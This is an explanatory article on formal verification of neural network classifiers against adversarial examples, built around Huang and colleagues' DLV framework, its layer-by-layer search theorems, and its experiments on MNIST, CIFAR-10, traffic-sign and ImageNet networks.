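# Verifying neural networks against families of input manipulations: guaranteed search for adversarial examples

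## Regions, manipulations and what a guarantee says

A neural network that classifies images can change its answer when someone alters an image too slightly for a person to notice. In neural network verification, a program called a verifier tries to prove that this cannot happen for a particular network and image, or else to find an altered image that shows it can. The verifier takes a trained network, one input, a set of nearby inputs and a list of permitted changes.

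Neural network verification grew out of program verification, the practice of proving that software meets a written specification. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) traces program verification to 1949, when Alan Turing proved a short factorial routine correct. Nobody can write a comparable specification for recognising a cat, so researchers prove narrower properties. The one they have studied most is robustness, meaning that a small change to the input should not change the network's answer.

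### Classifiers and adversarial examples

A feed-forward network passes numbers through a sequence of layers, always in one direction. The input is a vector, that is, a list of numbers. An image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, so its vector has 784 entries, each a brightness between 0 and 1. Every later layer consists of neurons. A neuron multiplies each value from the layer before by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. The number that comes out is the neuron's activation for that input. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, write the work of layer i as

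zᵢ = σ(Wᵢ zᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ)

where zᵢ₋₁ is the vector of activations from the previous layer, Wᵢ the matrix of weights, bᵢ the vector of biases and σ the nonlinear function. Training sets the weights and biases. The verifier reads them and treats them as constants.

Most networks in this literature use the rectified linear unit (ReLU) as σ, where ReLU(u) = max(0, u). *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) gives a small example with two inputs and three neurons in the first hidden layer. For the input (0, 1), the three weighted sums are 1, −2 and 1, and the ReLU turns them into the activations 1, 0 and 1. The graph of a ReLU consists of two straight pieces, so the graph of a network built only from weighted sums and ReLUs is made of flat pieces joined at creases. Exact verification methods depend heavily on this structure.

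The last layer of a classifier produces one score for each class, and the class with the highest score is the network's decision. The useful quantity for verification is the margin, which is the score of the original class minus the highest score of any other class. The decision stays the same as long as the margin is positive and changes if the margin becomes negative.

An adversarial example is an altered input that changes a network's classification when it should not. The survey by Huang and colleagues shows a traffic light that a network classifies as green until one pixel changes, and then as red, and a medical record whose classification flips with two misspelt words. They formally define an adversarial example as an input close to the original that a person would still give the original class but the network does not. Because a person cannot judge every candidate, a verifier has to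 use closeness as a substitute for human judgement, and somebody has to decide in advance what counts as close.

### The verification question

The distance between two inputs x and y depends on how one combines the differences between their entries. Researchers mostly use four measures. The table shows each measure for two changes to a 784-pixel image: turning a single pixel from black to white, and brightening every pixel by 0.1 (in an image with no pixel already close to white).

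| Distance | What it measures | One pixel, black to white | Every pixel 0.1 brighter |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | the number of entries that differ | 1 | 784 |
| L1 | the sum of the absolute differences | 1 | 78.4 |
| L2 | the square root of the sum of the squared differences | 1 | 2.8 |
| L∞ | the largest single difference | 1 | 0.1 |

The region around x is then the set of all inputs whose distance from x is at most some radius d. In the L∞ distance, the region is a box in which each pixel can change by up to d independently of the others. This suits faint changes spread over the whole image better than a bright speck. A speck that goes from black to white needs a radius of at least 1, which also admits the all-black and all-white images, as Albarghouthi points out. An L2 region of radius 1 lets only a few pixels change a lot. L∞ and L1 regions are more convenient, however, because they have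 flat sides that linear inequalities can describe exactly, whereas an L2 region is round.

The radius matters as much as the distance measure. If the radius is tiny, nearly any network passes, so passing is weak evidence of robustness. Meng, Bai and colleagues (2022) observe in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* that if the radius is large, the region includes images that truly belong to another class, so a change of answer is not necessarily an error.

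A region limits how far an input may move, and a family of manipulations specifies which changes may move it. A manipulation is one permitted change, such as raising a pixel by a fixed step or rotating the image. The term comes from *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* by Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016), who had in mind scratches, bad weather, and changes of camera angle or lighting. They claimed that their search is guaranteed to find a misclassification if the given region and family contain one. If the family lets every pixel take any value independently, the region alone determines which inputs the verifier must consider, and many papers pose the question this way without mentioning manipulations. With a narrower family, such as rotations, the reachable images are a small part of the region, and a proof covers only those images.

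A verification problem consists of a network, an input x, a region around x and a family of permitted manipulations. The claim to prove or refute is that the network gives the same class as x to every input that is in the region and can be reached from x by these manipulations. Here, an adversarial example is any such input that gets a different class.

The claim concerns one input. Huang and colleagues distinguish this "safety of an individual decision" from the usual statistical measure of a classifier, its probability of error over all the images it is likely to receive. A proof for one photograph of a stop sign does not extend to another, so each test image has to be verified separately. A proof also does not show that the decision is right, since the claim still holds if the network classifies a 7 as a 1 throughout the region.

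A person also chooses the region and the family of manipulations, based on knowledge of the application, and a verifier cannot check whether the choice was sensible. For example, a proof might cover independent changes to pixels when a driver cares about rain on the lens. Albarghouthi says that he, like some other researchers, finds it harder to decide what to prove about a network than to prove it.

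### Safe, unsafe or undecided

A run of a verifier can end in three ways. It can return "safe", meaning that no adversarial example exists for the question as posed. It can return an adversarial example, which is called falsification. Or it can stop without an answer, because it ran out of time or because the method was too coarse to settle the case.

A verification method can be too coarse to decide whether a region is safe. Suppose a method computes only a guaranteed lower and upper limit for each class's score over the whole region. If the first class always scores between 0.1 and 0.2 and the second between 0.3 and 0.4, the second class scores higher everywhere and the answer is "safe". If the second range is instead 0.15 to 0.4, the ranges overlap, so the first class might score higher somewhere. But the overlap may exist only because the limits are wider than the scores the network actually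 produces, so the method can neither prove nor refute that the region is safe.

Two terms describe how far one can rely on a verifier. It is sound if it never returns "safe" when an adversarial example exists. It is complete if, given enough time, it always settles the question, with a proof or with an adversarial example. Soundness alone is cheap, since a program that answers "undecided" to everything has it. (Definitions in the literature vary a little. Liu and colleagues, for instance, list termination, the requirement that the program finish after finitely many steps, as a separate property.)

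It is difficult to build a verifier that is sound, complete and reasonably fast, because verification is NP-hard and the running time of every known exact method can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. According to Meng and colleagues, developers usually give up one of these three properties. The early tools were sound and complete but could handle only small networks. Developers of many later tools gave up completeness, reasoning that a missed proof does less harm than a false one.

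The two definite answers also differ in how much trust they require. Anyone can check an adversarial example, however the tool found it, by measuring how far the altered input lies from x, confirming that the permitted manipulations produce it, and running the network once to read off the class. The annual competition for verifiers relies on this to settle conflicting answers, because nobody knows the true answer to most of its test questions beforehand. The tool that reports a violation must supply an input, which the organisers run through the network themselves, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. A correct answer of either kind earns 10 points, an undecided one earns none, and a wrong one loses 150. The 2026 rules require the input to lie exactly within the specified region. Even so, rounding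 may cause an example almost on the border between two classes to pass on one machine and fail on another.

There is no comparably short check for "safe". *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) explains why, using complexity theory. NP is the class of problems in which every "yes" has short evidence that a computer can check quickly. For ReLU networks, the question "does an adversarial example exist?" is in NP, and the evidence is the example itself. If every "no" also had such short evidence, NP would equal coNP. Whether the two are equal is a major open problem, and they may well differ.

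Some verifiers write out a proof, which can be long. In the form that *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes, the proof is a tree that repeats the verifier's division of the question into cases. Each branch ends in a list of multipliers. Multiplying the inequalities that describe the case by these numbers and adding the results gives a contradiction such as 0 ≥ 1, so the case contains no adversarial example. A separate, much simpler program can check the tree by doing these sums. The user then has to trust the checker instead of the verifier, which is a real gain, since *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes verifiers as complex software, tuned for speed and usually too intricate to verify themselves. Without such a proof, a "safe" result depends on both the verifier's algorithm and its code, where, as *Abstraction-Based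 Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes, a bug can undo a guarantee that the mathematics supports.

### Why testing and brute force fall short

An attack looks for adversarial examples faster than a verifier by using heuristics, often following the gradient in the direction that reduces the margin most steeply. An adversarial example found this way settles the question as firmly as one found by a verifier, but a failed attack leaves the question open because it does not account for the parts of the region it never searched. Kwiatkowska makes this distinction in *Safety Verification for Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, writing that verification aims to rule out adversarial examples, which heuristic search cannot do.

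Two tiny networks show how a clean test can mislead. Each has one input, two hidden neurons that compute ReLU(x − 0.5) and ReLU(0.5 − x), and two classes. The second class always scores 0, so the first class's score is the margin. For both networks, the original input is x = 0, the region is the interval from 0 to 1, and the family of manipulations allows any shift within that region.

- Network A has the margin ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − x) − 0.1.
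- Network B has the margin 0.6 − ReLU(x − 0.5) − ReLU(0.5 − x).

The two ReLU terms together equal the distance of x from 0.5. Network A's margin therefore starts at 0.4, falls to zero at x = 0.4, is negative between 0.4 and 0.6, and rises again. Every point strictly between 0.4 and 0.6 is an adversarial example. Network B's margin starts at 0.1, rises to 0.6 at x = 0.5 and falls back to 0.1 at x = 1. Network B is safe because its margin never drops below 0.1.

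Suppose a tester tries only the points 0, 0.25, 0.75 and 1. Network A gives the margins 0.4, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.4, and network B gives 0.1, 0.35, 0.35 and 0.1. Neither network changes its class at these points. Judged by the smallest margin, network A looks more robust, although a fifth of its region consists of adversarial examples. Testing more points would soon find some of them, but no number of test points would prove network B safe without a further argument about its behaviour between the points.

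A person can check a network with one input by plotting its output. With a few hundred inputs, trying every variant of an image is infeasible even when the changes are tiny. If each pixel of a 28 by 28 image with 256 grey levels can change by at most one level, an L∞ radius of 1/255 (about 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1), then each pixel has three possible values, or two if it is already fully black or white. The 784 pixels together give up to 3^784 variants, or about 10^374. A computer that ran the network 10^18 times a second would need about 10^356 seconds to try them all, and the universe is less than 10^18 seconds old. If pixels can take any real value in the region, there are infinitely many variants. A verifier therefore has to use arguments that each cover an enormous set of inputs, and run the network on only a few.

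## The first framework, 2010 to 2017: exhaustive search in small steps

Before 2016, researchers could prove properties only of networks with a handful of neurons. They could attack large networks, but they learned little if the attack failed. In October 2016, Huang and colleagues proposed a way to get guarantees for larger networks. Their program crosses the input region in small steps, runs the network after each step and checks whether the class has changed. Because the search visits finitely many points in a region that may contain infinitely many, it is hard to say when it justifies the answer "safe".

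### Verification before 2016

The 2018 survey *Automated Verification of Neural Networks* traces the field to a 2010 paper by Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella. Their network predicted the position of a robot arm's tip from the angles of its six joints. It had three hidden neurons, and they trained it on 141 examples. They wanted to prove that the predicted position never leaves a safe zone, so they were checking the range of the network's outputs rather than how it classifies inputs.

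The neurons used the sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped function that is difficult for solvers to handle. Pulina and Tacchella therefore built a simplified network that allows for every output the real one can produce and possibly some others, and gave it to an existing solver, HySAT. If the simplified network's outputs always stay within the safe range, so do the real network's. If HySAT finds an input that takes the simplified network's output outside that range, the real network's output for that input may still be safe. In that case the counterexample is spurious, and the program makes the approximation finer and tries again. Pulina and Tacchella also added spurious counterexamples to the training data, which brought the network's outputs closer to the safe range.

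The blog post *Thoughts on "An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks"* (2016) objects that an engineer who needs outputs in a certain range can clip them, and can calculate a robot arm's position exactly from its joint angles without machine learning. The post also questions whether the method applies to classifiers, for which it was unclear what "safe" would mean. Size was another obstacle, since a small classifier for handwritten digits can have over 20,000 neurons in its first layer.

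Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, studied much larger networks, including one with 23 layers. They wanted to find the L∞ distance from an image to its nearest adversarial example, which other researchers call the maximum safe radius. They could write the problem down exactly, but each ReLU has two possible states, depending on whether its input is negative, and a network with many ReLUs has too many combinations of states to try them all.

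So they fixed every ReLU in the state that the original image puts it in. Among inputs that leave all the ReLUs in those states, the network is a single linear function, so a linear program (an optimisation problem with only linear constraints) can quickly find the nearest input where the class changes. Any adversarial example it finds is real, but a closer one may exist where some ReLU is in the other state. Network A from the previous section has an adversarial pocket between 0.4 and 0.6. From the original input x = 0 up to x = 0.5, the ReLU states stay the same and the margin is 0.4 − x, so the method correctly finds that the class changes at 0.4. If the pocket had begun beyond 0.5, the method would have missed it. The method can therefore overestimate the safe radius, and it cannot prove that a region is safe.

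Bastani and colleagues used the method to show that attacks can be a misleading test of robustness. They retrained a digit classifier on adversarial examples from an older attack. The retrained network appeared more robust than the original when measured with that attack, but not when measured with the linear program.

Gradient attacks are faster still but have even weaker guarantees. The fast gradient sign method changes every pixel by a fixed amount ε in the direction that increases the network's error. On network A with ε = 1, it moves the input from 0 to 1, where the margin is 0.4 again, so it skips the whole pocket and finds no adversarial example.

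### Safety in a region and safety for a set of manipulations

Huang and colleagues presented the final version of their framework at the Computer Aided Verification conference in 2017. The paper's Definition 1, general safety, does not mention manipulations. It applies to any layer k of a network whose layers are numbered from 0, the input, to n, the output. The input x produces a vector of activations in layer k, and ηₖ is a region around this vector. The network is safe for x and ηₖ if every vector in ηₖ leads to the same class as x after passing through the remaining layers.

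For k = 0, the vector is the image itself, and general safety is the familiar claim that no image in the region gets a different class. For a deeper layer, the claim is about the network's hidden activations. The framework assumes that a person would put everything in the region in the same class as x. People can judge this for images but not for hidden activations, because nobody can tell what a list of activations depicts by looking at it.

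A program cannot check every point in a continuous region, so the framework searches the region in steps. Each step is a manipulation that moves one activation vector to another. The manipulation also defines a box, or hyper-rectangle, containing every vector whose entries each lie between their old and new values. This box contains the points that the step passes over without checking. In two dimensions, the move from (0, 0) to (1, 1) has the unit square as its box. The move from (0, 0) to (1, 0) changes only one entry, so its box is a line segment.

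The steps available at a point should cover every direction. Huang and colleagues call a set of manipulations valid at a point if the point lies strictly inside the union of their boxes. In two dimensions, four diagonal moves satisfy this because their squares surround the point. Diagonal moves only up and to the right would leave the point at a corner, and four moves along the axes would cover only a cross. In d dimensions, a valid set needs at least 2^d manipulations, since each box extends into only one of the 2^d "quadrants" around the point. For a handwritten digit with 784 pixels, that is at least 10^236 manipulations.

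A ladder is a sequence of steps. It starts at the activation vector of x, and each rung comes from applying a valid manipulation to the rung before. The ladder ends where its next step would leave the region. For a search to count as exhaustive, the set of ladders needs two properties:

- It is complete if, at every rung, there is a ladder for each valid step that one could take next. The ladders then form a tree that branches in every permitted way. (This has nothing to do with a complete verifier, which always settles the question.)
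- It is covering if the boxes of the manipulations along the ladders together contain the whole region.

The framework then counts the class changes between neighbouring rungs on each ladder. The largest count on any ladder is the total variation of the region, an idea that Huang and colleagues adapted from mathematical analysis. If the total variation is zero, the class never changes on any ladder, so every rung has the same class as x, where all ladders start.

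This gives the second notion of safety, Definition 5. A network is safe for x with respect to the region ηₖ and the set of manipulations Δₖ if the region has zero variation for a complete and covering set of ladders. A program can check this condition by running the network at finitely many points, but it cannot check general safety this way. An attack that repeatedly follows the gradient does not establish safety under this definition, because it climbs a single ladder with no branches and the boxes along that ladder do not cover the region.

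### When the search justifies "safe"

By Theorem 1, general safety implies safety with respect to any set of manipulations. All the rungs lie in the region, so if every point in the region has the class of x, every rung does too. A class change on a ladder therefore always disproves general safety for that layer, regardless of the size of the search's steps.

The opposite direction is harder, as network A shows. Its region is the interval from 0 to 1, and the original input is 0. Suppose the permitted manipulations move the input left or right by a fixed step. The table gives the search result for four step lengths.

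| Step | Points visited | Margins | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1 | 0.4, 0.4 | safe for these manipulations |
| 1/2 | 0, 0.5, 1 | 0.4, −0.1, 0.4 | adversarial example at 0.5 |
| 1/3 | 0, 0.33, 0.67, 1 | 0.4, 0.07, 0.07, 0.4 | safe for these manipulations |
| 1/4 | 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 0.4, 0.15, −0.1, 0.15, 0.4 | adversarial example at 0.5 |

With a step of 1, the ladders are complete and covering, and the variation is zero. The network satisfies Definition 5 even though a fifth of its region consists of adversarial examples. It assigns the same class to 0 and 1, so a single step between them misses the adversarial examples in between. Steps of 0.25 reveal them because one of the steps lands on 0.5.

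Huang and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring manipulations to be minimal. A manipulation is minimal if one cannot split it into two finer manipulations that meet at a point whose class differs from the classes at both ends. A minimal manipulation therefore cannot begin and end in one class and pass over another. Its two ends may have different classes, since the search would detect that anyway. On network A, the step from 0 to 1 is not minimal, because one can split it at 0.5. All the steps of length 0.25 are minimal.

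A shorter step can miss a pocket that a longer one finds. Steps of 1/3 miss this pocket, while steps of 1/2 find it because 0.5 lies inside. The steps would have to be shorter than the pocket's width of 0.2 to be certain of landing in it wherever it lay, and somebody running the search would not know that width in advance.

Theorem 2 states that if all the manipulations are minimal, safety with respect to them implies general safety. To see why, suppose some point y in the region had a different class from x. The ladders cover the region, so y lies in the box of some manipulation that starts at a rung. That rung has the class of x, because the variation is zero. The set of ladders is complete, so one of them includes this step, and the point where the step ends also has the class of x. This assumes that the step ends inside the region, as it does when the steps fit the region exactly. The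 step has the class of x at both ends and a different class at y in between. One could therefore split it at y, which contradicts the assumption that it is minimal.

Together, the two theorems turn a question about infinitely many points into a finite search. The program only has to run the network at each rung, without translating it into a formula as Pulina and Tacchella did. Each run takes little computation even for a large network, so the search time depends mainly on the number of rungs.

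### Mapping the search into hidden layers

Huang and colleagues expected deeper layers to represent an image in a more regular form, in which the classes are easier to separate. They therefore designed the framework's search to start at some layer and continue into deeper ones, using progressively finer manipulations.

This requires a region in each layer. Let φₖ be the function that computes layer k from layer k − 1, and let ψₖ be its inverse. Definition 6 requires each region to contain the activation vector of x. It also requires the region ηₖ, when ψₖ maps it back, to cover the previous region ηₖ₋₁. Every vector in ηₖ₋₁ then has a counterpart in ηₖ, so if the network is safe on ηₖ in the general sense, it is also safe on ηₖ₋₁. Repeating this argument layer by layer extends the result back to the input.

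The manipulations must also correspond between layers. Under Definition 7, a manipulation in layer k − 1 is refinable in layer k if a chain of valid manipulations in layer k connects the layer-k versions of its start and end points. If every valid manipulation throughout ηₖ₋₁ is refinable in layer k, then Δₖ is a refinement by layer.

Network A has a single hidden layer with two activations, h₁ = ReLU(x − 0.5) and h₂ = ReLU(0.5 − x). The input 0 gives (0, 0.5) and the input 1 gives (0.5, 0), so the step from 0 to 1 in the input layer becomes a move between these two points in the hidden layer. Suppose the manipulations in the hidden layer change either activation, or both, by 0.25. One chain between the points runs through (0, 0.25), (0, 0) and (0.25, 0). The margin is h₁ + h₂ − 0.1, which is −0.1 at (0, 0), so the class changes there. The input x = 0.5 produces these activations. The search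 found nothing with one coarse step in the input layer, but it finds the pocket after refining that step in the hidden layer.

By Theorem 3, if Δₖ is a refinement by layer, safety with respect to Δₖ in layer k implies safety with respect to Δₖ₋₁ in layer k − 1. If a step in layer k − 1 changed the class, the corresponding chain in layer k would start in one class and end in another. The class would therefore have to change somewhere along the chain, and the search in layer k would find the change. The converse fails on network A, where the coarse search in the input layer returns "safe" but the finer search in the hidden layer does not.

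The resulting algorithm checks the network one layer at a time. It chooses a region and a set of manipulations that satisfy these conditions, then tests whether the region has zero variation. If the class changes, it reports an adversarial example. Otherwise it reports that the network is safe for this region and these manipulations, and moves on to the next layer. It stops at a chosen layer or when time runs out.

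But a class change in a hidden layer may not be an adversarial example, because some activation vectors do not correspond to any input. Network B has the same two hidden neurons as network A, and its margin is 0.6 − h₁ − h₂. As x rises from 0 to 1, the activations move from (0, 0.5) to (0, 0) and then to (0.5, 0). A box that contains this whole path must also contain (0.5, 0.5), where the margin is −0.4, so the search would find a class change there. But h₁ is 0.5 only when x = 1, and h₂ is 0.5 only when x = 0, so no input produces both. The class change is spurious, like the counterexamples in Pulina and Tacchella's simplified network, and network B is safe.

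The program therefore has to check whether an input in η₀ produces the activations it has found. Many inputs may also share the same activations, since a ReLU turns every negative number into 0. Any of these inputs will do as long as it lies in η₀, because they all get the same class. If the search begins in a hidden layer and the user has not specified η₀, Huang and colleagues suggest checking only that some input produces the activations and gets a different class. This check does not itself limit how far the new image is from the original.

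### A two-dimensional example

Huang and colleagues demonstrated the framework on a network small enough to plot. The network classifies points in the plane as above or below a curve. It has two inputs, three hidden layers of 20 ReLU neurons each, and two outputs. After training on 5,000 points, its accuracy was above 99%.

The input is x = (3.59, 1.11), and each coordinate can vary by up to 1 in either direction. The region η₀ is the square from 2.59 to 4.59 horizontally and from 0.11 to 2.11 vertically. Each manipulation changes one or both coordinates by exactly 1, which gives eight possible moves. The search visits x, the four corners of the square and the midpoints of its sides. All nine points have the same class, so the network is safe with respect to these manipulations. However, the square also contains points of the other class, which the search misses.

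The tool then moved to the first hidden layer, where it selected two of the 20 neurons. It let the activation of one vary by 3.6 in either direction and the other by 3.52, and refined the manipulations to match. The new manipulations, when mapped back to the plane, reach additional points inside the square, and the network assigns one of these points to the other class. The tool had declared the network safe in the input layer, but the network is unsafe in the first hidden layer.

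The two answers are consistent because they concern different sets of manipulations, but the first was of little use to somebody who wanted to know about the whole square. The example is weaker evidence that one needs the hidden layer to find the change, since a finer grid in the input layer would probably have found it too. Steps of 0.1 give 21 × 21 = 441 points, which a laptop can check almost instantly. And since the network is so accurate, the curve itself probably runs through the square. If so, the points beyond it belong to the other class, and the network is right to change its answer. The square would then violate the framework's assumption that everything in the region belongs to one class.

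### What the guarantee depends on

The paper's main claim is that the method finds adversarial examples if they exist in the given region and for the given manipulations. Read in terms of Definition 5, this is nearly automatic, since a search that visits every rung will find any rung with a different class. The stronger reading is that after an unsuccessful search, the region η₀ contains no adversarial example at all. That conclusion needs three conditions:

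- The ladders are complete and covering, and the program searches all of them.
- Every manipulation is minimal in the layer where the search takes place.
- If this is a hidden layer, its region contains the activations of every input in η₀.

Theorem 3 cannot replace the second condition, because it shows only that safety with respect to manipulations in one layer implies the same kind of safety in the previous layer. Without minimality, the chain of implications proves only that no ladder of coarse steps in the input layer reaches a class change, and this is true of network A for a step of 1.

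Huang and colleagues write that computing minimal manipulations "is not practical", and that even determining whether a given set is minimal is generally intractable for a deep network. By definition, a step with the same class at both ends is minimal only if no point in its box has a different class. Proving this is the original verification problem for a smaller region.

Exact refinement by layer also took too much computation, because it tended to produce very small steps. The tool therefore accepts a chain that stops short of its target, as long as the target lies in the box of the chain's last step and that step is no longer than a chosen precision, which was 0.1 in the two-dimensional example. The argument for Theorem 3 relies on the chain ending exactly at the target. With the looser rule, the program may never check the target itself, so one again has to assume that the class does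 not change within a step.

Their defence is that images are discrete. Each pixel in an ordinary digital image takes one of 256 values, so the search cannot miss anything between two neighbouring values. One can refine the manipulations until they reach this unit step, at which point the search has ruled out every adversarial image in the region. Kwiatkowska (2018) gave the same condition in a talk, *Safety verification for deep neural networks*, saying that the search is exhaustive if the manipulations are minimal, "e.g. unit steps".

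For digital images, this is a good answer in principle. If the input of network A were a single pixel with 256 grey levels, 256 runs of the network would cover every possible input, and 50 of them would reveal adversarial examples. A step that changes two pixels by one level each skips the two images in which only one of them has changed, but a family that also contains the single-pixel steps reaches those images separately. The argument does not extend to inputs that can take any real value. It also does not provide a natural unit step for searching a hidden layer, where the activations are real numbers and a change of one grey level in the input can change them by different amounts.

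The larger problem is the number of images to check. Searching the full region in unit steps is brute force and infeasible even for a handwritten digit, and Huang and colleagues describe this search as exhaustive but impractical. To finish in a reasonable time, the program has to take larger steps, which may not be minimal, or change only some of the pixels or neurons.

Their tool changes only some of the neurons. In *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, Goodfellow and Papernot (2017) recognised that it could handle much larger networks than Pulina and Tacchella's system, but objected that it assumes only a subset of the hidden neurons matters for each input. The search could miss an adversarial example that depends on other neurons, so they concluded that the tool cannot give an absolute guarantee. An adversarial example that the tool finds and traces back to a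 real image is valid even if this assumption is wrong.

To justify "safe" with larger steps, a verifier needs another way to rule out class changes between the points it visits. Reluplex, a solver published in 2017, avoids gaps between points by analysing the continuous region directly. Kwiatkowska's group later replaced minimality with a limit on how fast the network's output can change.

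## How the first tool searched, and what it found

Huang and colleagues implemented their framework in a Python program called DLV (Deep Learning Verification). DLV reads networks built with Keras, a common software library, so they could test networks that other people had designed. On a laptop, it found adversarial examples for a network with 138 million parameters (the weights and biases learned in training). To handle such large networks, DLV changes only a small share of the neurons in a layer and does not try every combination of changes. As a result, its "safe" answers prove much less than the framework's theorems do.

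### Choosing neurons and steps

The user gives DLV a network, an image, the layer where the search should start and the number of neurons it may change there. DLV runs the network on the image and averages the activations in that layer. It then selects the neurons whose activations are furthest from the average, in either direction. Suppose the activations are 0, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 4, and the user lets DLV change two neurons. The average is 1, so DLV selects the neurons at 4 and 0, which are 3 and 1 away from it.

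Huang and colleagues reasoned that extreme activations represent more explicit knowledge about the image, so changing them is more likely to change the class. This is only a rule of thumb, since the neuron at 0.3 in the example might have a large weight in the final score and DLV would still not select it. They also tried selecting neurons by derivatives, which measure how strongly a neuron affects later layers, but this worked less well in their experiments.

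The region also depends on two settings, the step length s (called the span) and the number of steps m allowed in each direction. A selected neuron with activation a can therefore move between a − s·m and a + s·m. In all the published experiments, s and m were both 1, so each selected neuron in the starting layer could take only three values: a − 1, a and a + 1.

For each selected neuron, a manipulation subtracts one span, adds one span or leaves the value unchanged, and it must change at least one neuron. Two neurons allow 3 × 3 − 1 = 8 manipulations, the eight moves in the two-dimensional example of the previous section, and n neurons allow 3ⁿ − 1.

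### Moving between layers and back to an image

If DLV finds no class change in the starting layer, it continues to the next one. For each neuron it selected before, DLV picks one neuron in the next layer that depends on that neuron, choosing the one whose activation is furthest from the next layer's average. It then needs a region and a step length for the new layer.

DLV does this with Z3, a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, which decides whether a logical formula has a solution. The formula can include statements of linear arithmetic, for example. DLV uses Z3 to check whether the new region covers the old one, and enlarges the new region until it does. Z3 then searches for spans that let a chain of steps in the new layer reproduce every step in the old layer to within the precision ε.

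These formulas are demanding because they must hold for every point in the old region and every manipulation. The formula for searching within a layer is simpler because it holds if some permitted combination of changes alters the class.

To find out which class a set of altered activations leads to, DLV reconstructs an image that would produce them, working backwards one layer at a time. For a piecewise linear layer, such as a ReLU layer, Z3 finds activations in the previous layer that would give the required result. For a sigmoid layer, DLV applies the inverse function. It then runs the network on the reconstructed image to get its class.

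This gives the user an image when DLV reports a class change. The image may differ visibly from the original, because the settings limit how much the hidden activations can change but not how much the pixels can.

### Dividing the neurons into features

On the MNIST digits, Huang and colleagues let DLV change up to 150 of the 21,632 neurons in the first hidden layer. With three values per neuron, this allows 3^150 − 1 joint manipulations, or about 4 × 10^71. Trying them all at a million network runs per second would take more than 10^58 years.

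DLV avoids this by dividing the selected neurons into groups, called features, and checking one feature at a time. For MNIST, each feature has five neurons, giving 30 features. Five neurons allow 3^5 − 1 = 242 manipulations, so 30 features allow 30 × 242 = 7,260, which a laptop can check in minutes.

The saving depends on the assumption that features are independent. Huang and colleagues argue that features in an image of a dog, such as the shapes of the eyes and ears, can vary separately, and that features become more explicit in deeper layers. But DLV forms features by the neurons' distance from the average activation, the same rule it uses to select neurons, rather than by identifying eyes or ears. Five neurons grouped this way may not correspond to anything a person would recognise.

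Checking features separately could miss an adversarial example even if the features were truly independent. Suppose there are two features of one neuron each, with activations u and v that both start at 0 and can change to −1 or 1. Let the margin be 1.5 − u − v. The features are independent in the usual sense, because the effect of u on the margin doesn't depend on v. Raising either activation alone to 1 lowers the margin from 1.5 to 0.5, and the class stays the same. Raising both lowers it to −0.5, and the class changes. A search that changes one feature at a time misses this adversarial example.

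Adversarial examples often arise this way. Huang and colleagues cite the argument by Ian Goodfellow and others that linear behaviour in high-dimensional spaces is enough to cause them, because the effects of many small changes add up when a network behaves almost linearly. Checking features separately would be conclusive only if every class change could be produced within a single feature, and nobody has shown this for the networks in the experiments.

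In practice, DLV also combines changes. Many of its adversarial examples have far more than five altered neurons, so the search must keep some changes to earlier features when it moves on to later ones. The result then depends on which changes it keeps. In the two-feature example, raising v changes the class if the search has kept u at 1, but only brings the margin back to 1.5 if it has kept u at −1.

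DLV can search in two ways. Single-path search goes through the features in one order, which the heuristic chooses. Multi-path search uses Monte Carlo tree search to explore many orders at random. This makes it more likely to find a harmful combination, but it cannot show that the combinations it never tried are harmless. If the features were as independent as Huang and colleagues assume, their order would not matter and there would be little reason to try more than one.

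### Experiments on four kinds of image

Huang and colleagues ran DLV on a MacBook Pro with a 2.7 GHz Intel Core i5 processor and 8 GB of memory. They used networks for four image datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes), the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, and ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes). The table gives the settings, and its last column counts manipulations of one feature at a time.

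| Images | Starting layer | Neurons DLV may change | Features of five neurons | Manipulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 150 | 30 | 7,260 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 500 | 100 | 24,200 |
| Traffic signs | 1 | 1,000 | 200 | 48,400 |
| ImageNet | 2 | 20,000 | 4,000 | 968,000 |

The MNIST network has 12 layers and 600,810 parameters, took half an hour to train, and is more than 99% accurate. DLV took up to several minutes to find an adversarial example. For most images, changing at most 100 neurons in the first hidden layer was enough to change the class, and for some, changing fewer than 30 was enough.

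Huang and colleagues also ran DLV on MNIST images with a limit of 40 changed neurons, and it got through every layer of the network, reporting "safe" at each one. But most images changed class within 100 changed neurons, so a "safe" result at 40 is often weak evidence of safety at a somewhat higher limit.

The CIFAR-10 network has 1,250,858 parameters and took more than 12 hours to train. DLV took between a few seconds and 20 minutes to find adversarial examples. The result depends on the settings. In one series of images, Huang and colleagues raised the limit from 25 neurons to 145 in steps of 20, and DLV reported "safe" until the last step, when it found an image that the network classified as a truck. Changing each of n neurons by 1 moves the activation vector a Euclidean distance of √n, so the furthest point was 5 away at the first setting and about 12 away at the last. Huang and colleagues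 acknowledge that a person can see the changes in the CIFAR-10 images, but they consider the network's new answers wrong.

The published adversarial examples for traffic signs came from single-path search. They are closer to the method's intended use, because a self-driving car has to classify signs correctly, but they are altered image files rather than photographs of altered signs.

The largest network was VGG16, a 16-layer ImageNet classifier with 138,357,544 parameters, which Huang and colleagues downloaded already trained. Some of the class changes were between similar dog breeds that many people could not tell apart either, such as from boxer to Rhodesian ridgeback or from Great Pyrenees to kuvasz. In a more serious error, the network classified a street sign as a bird house after DLV changed 6,346 of the 3,211,264 neurons (0.2%) in the second layer.

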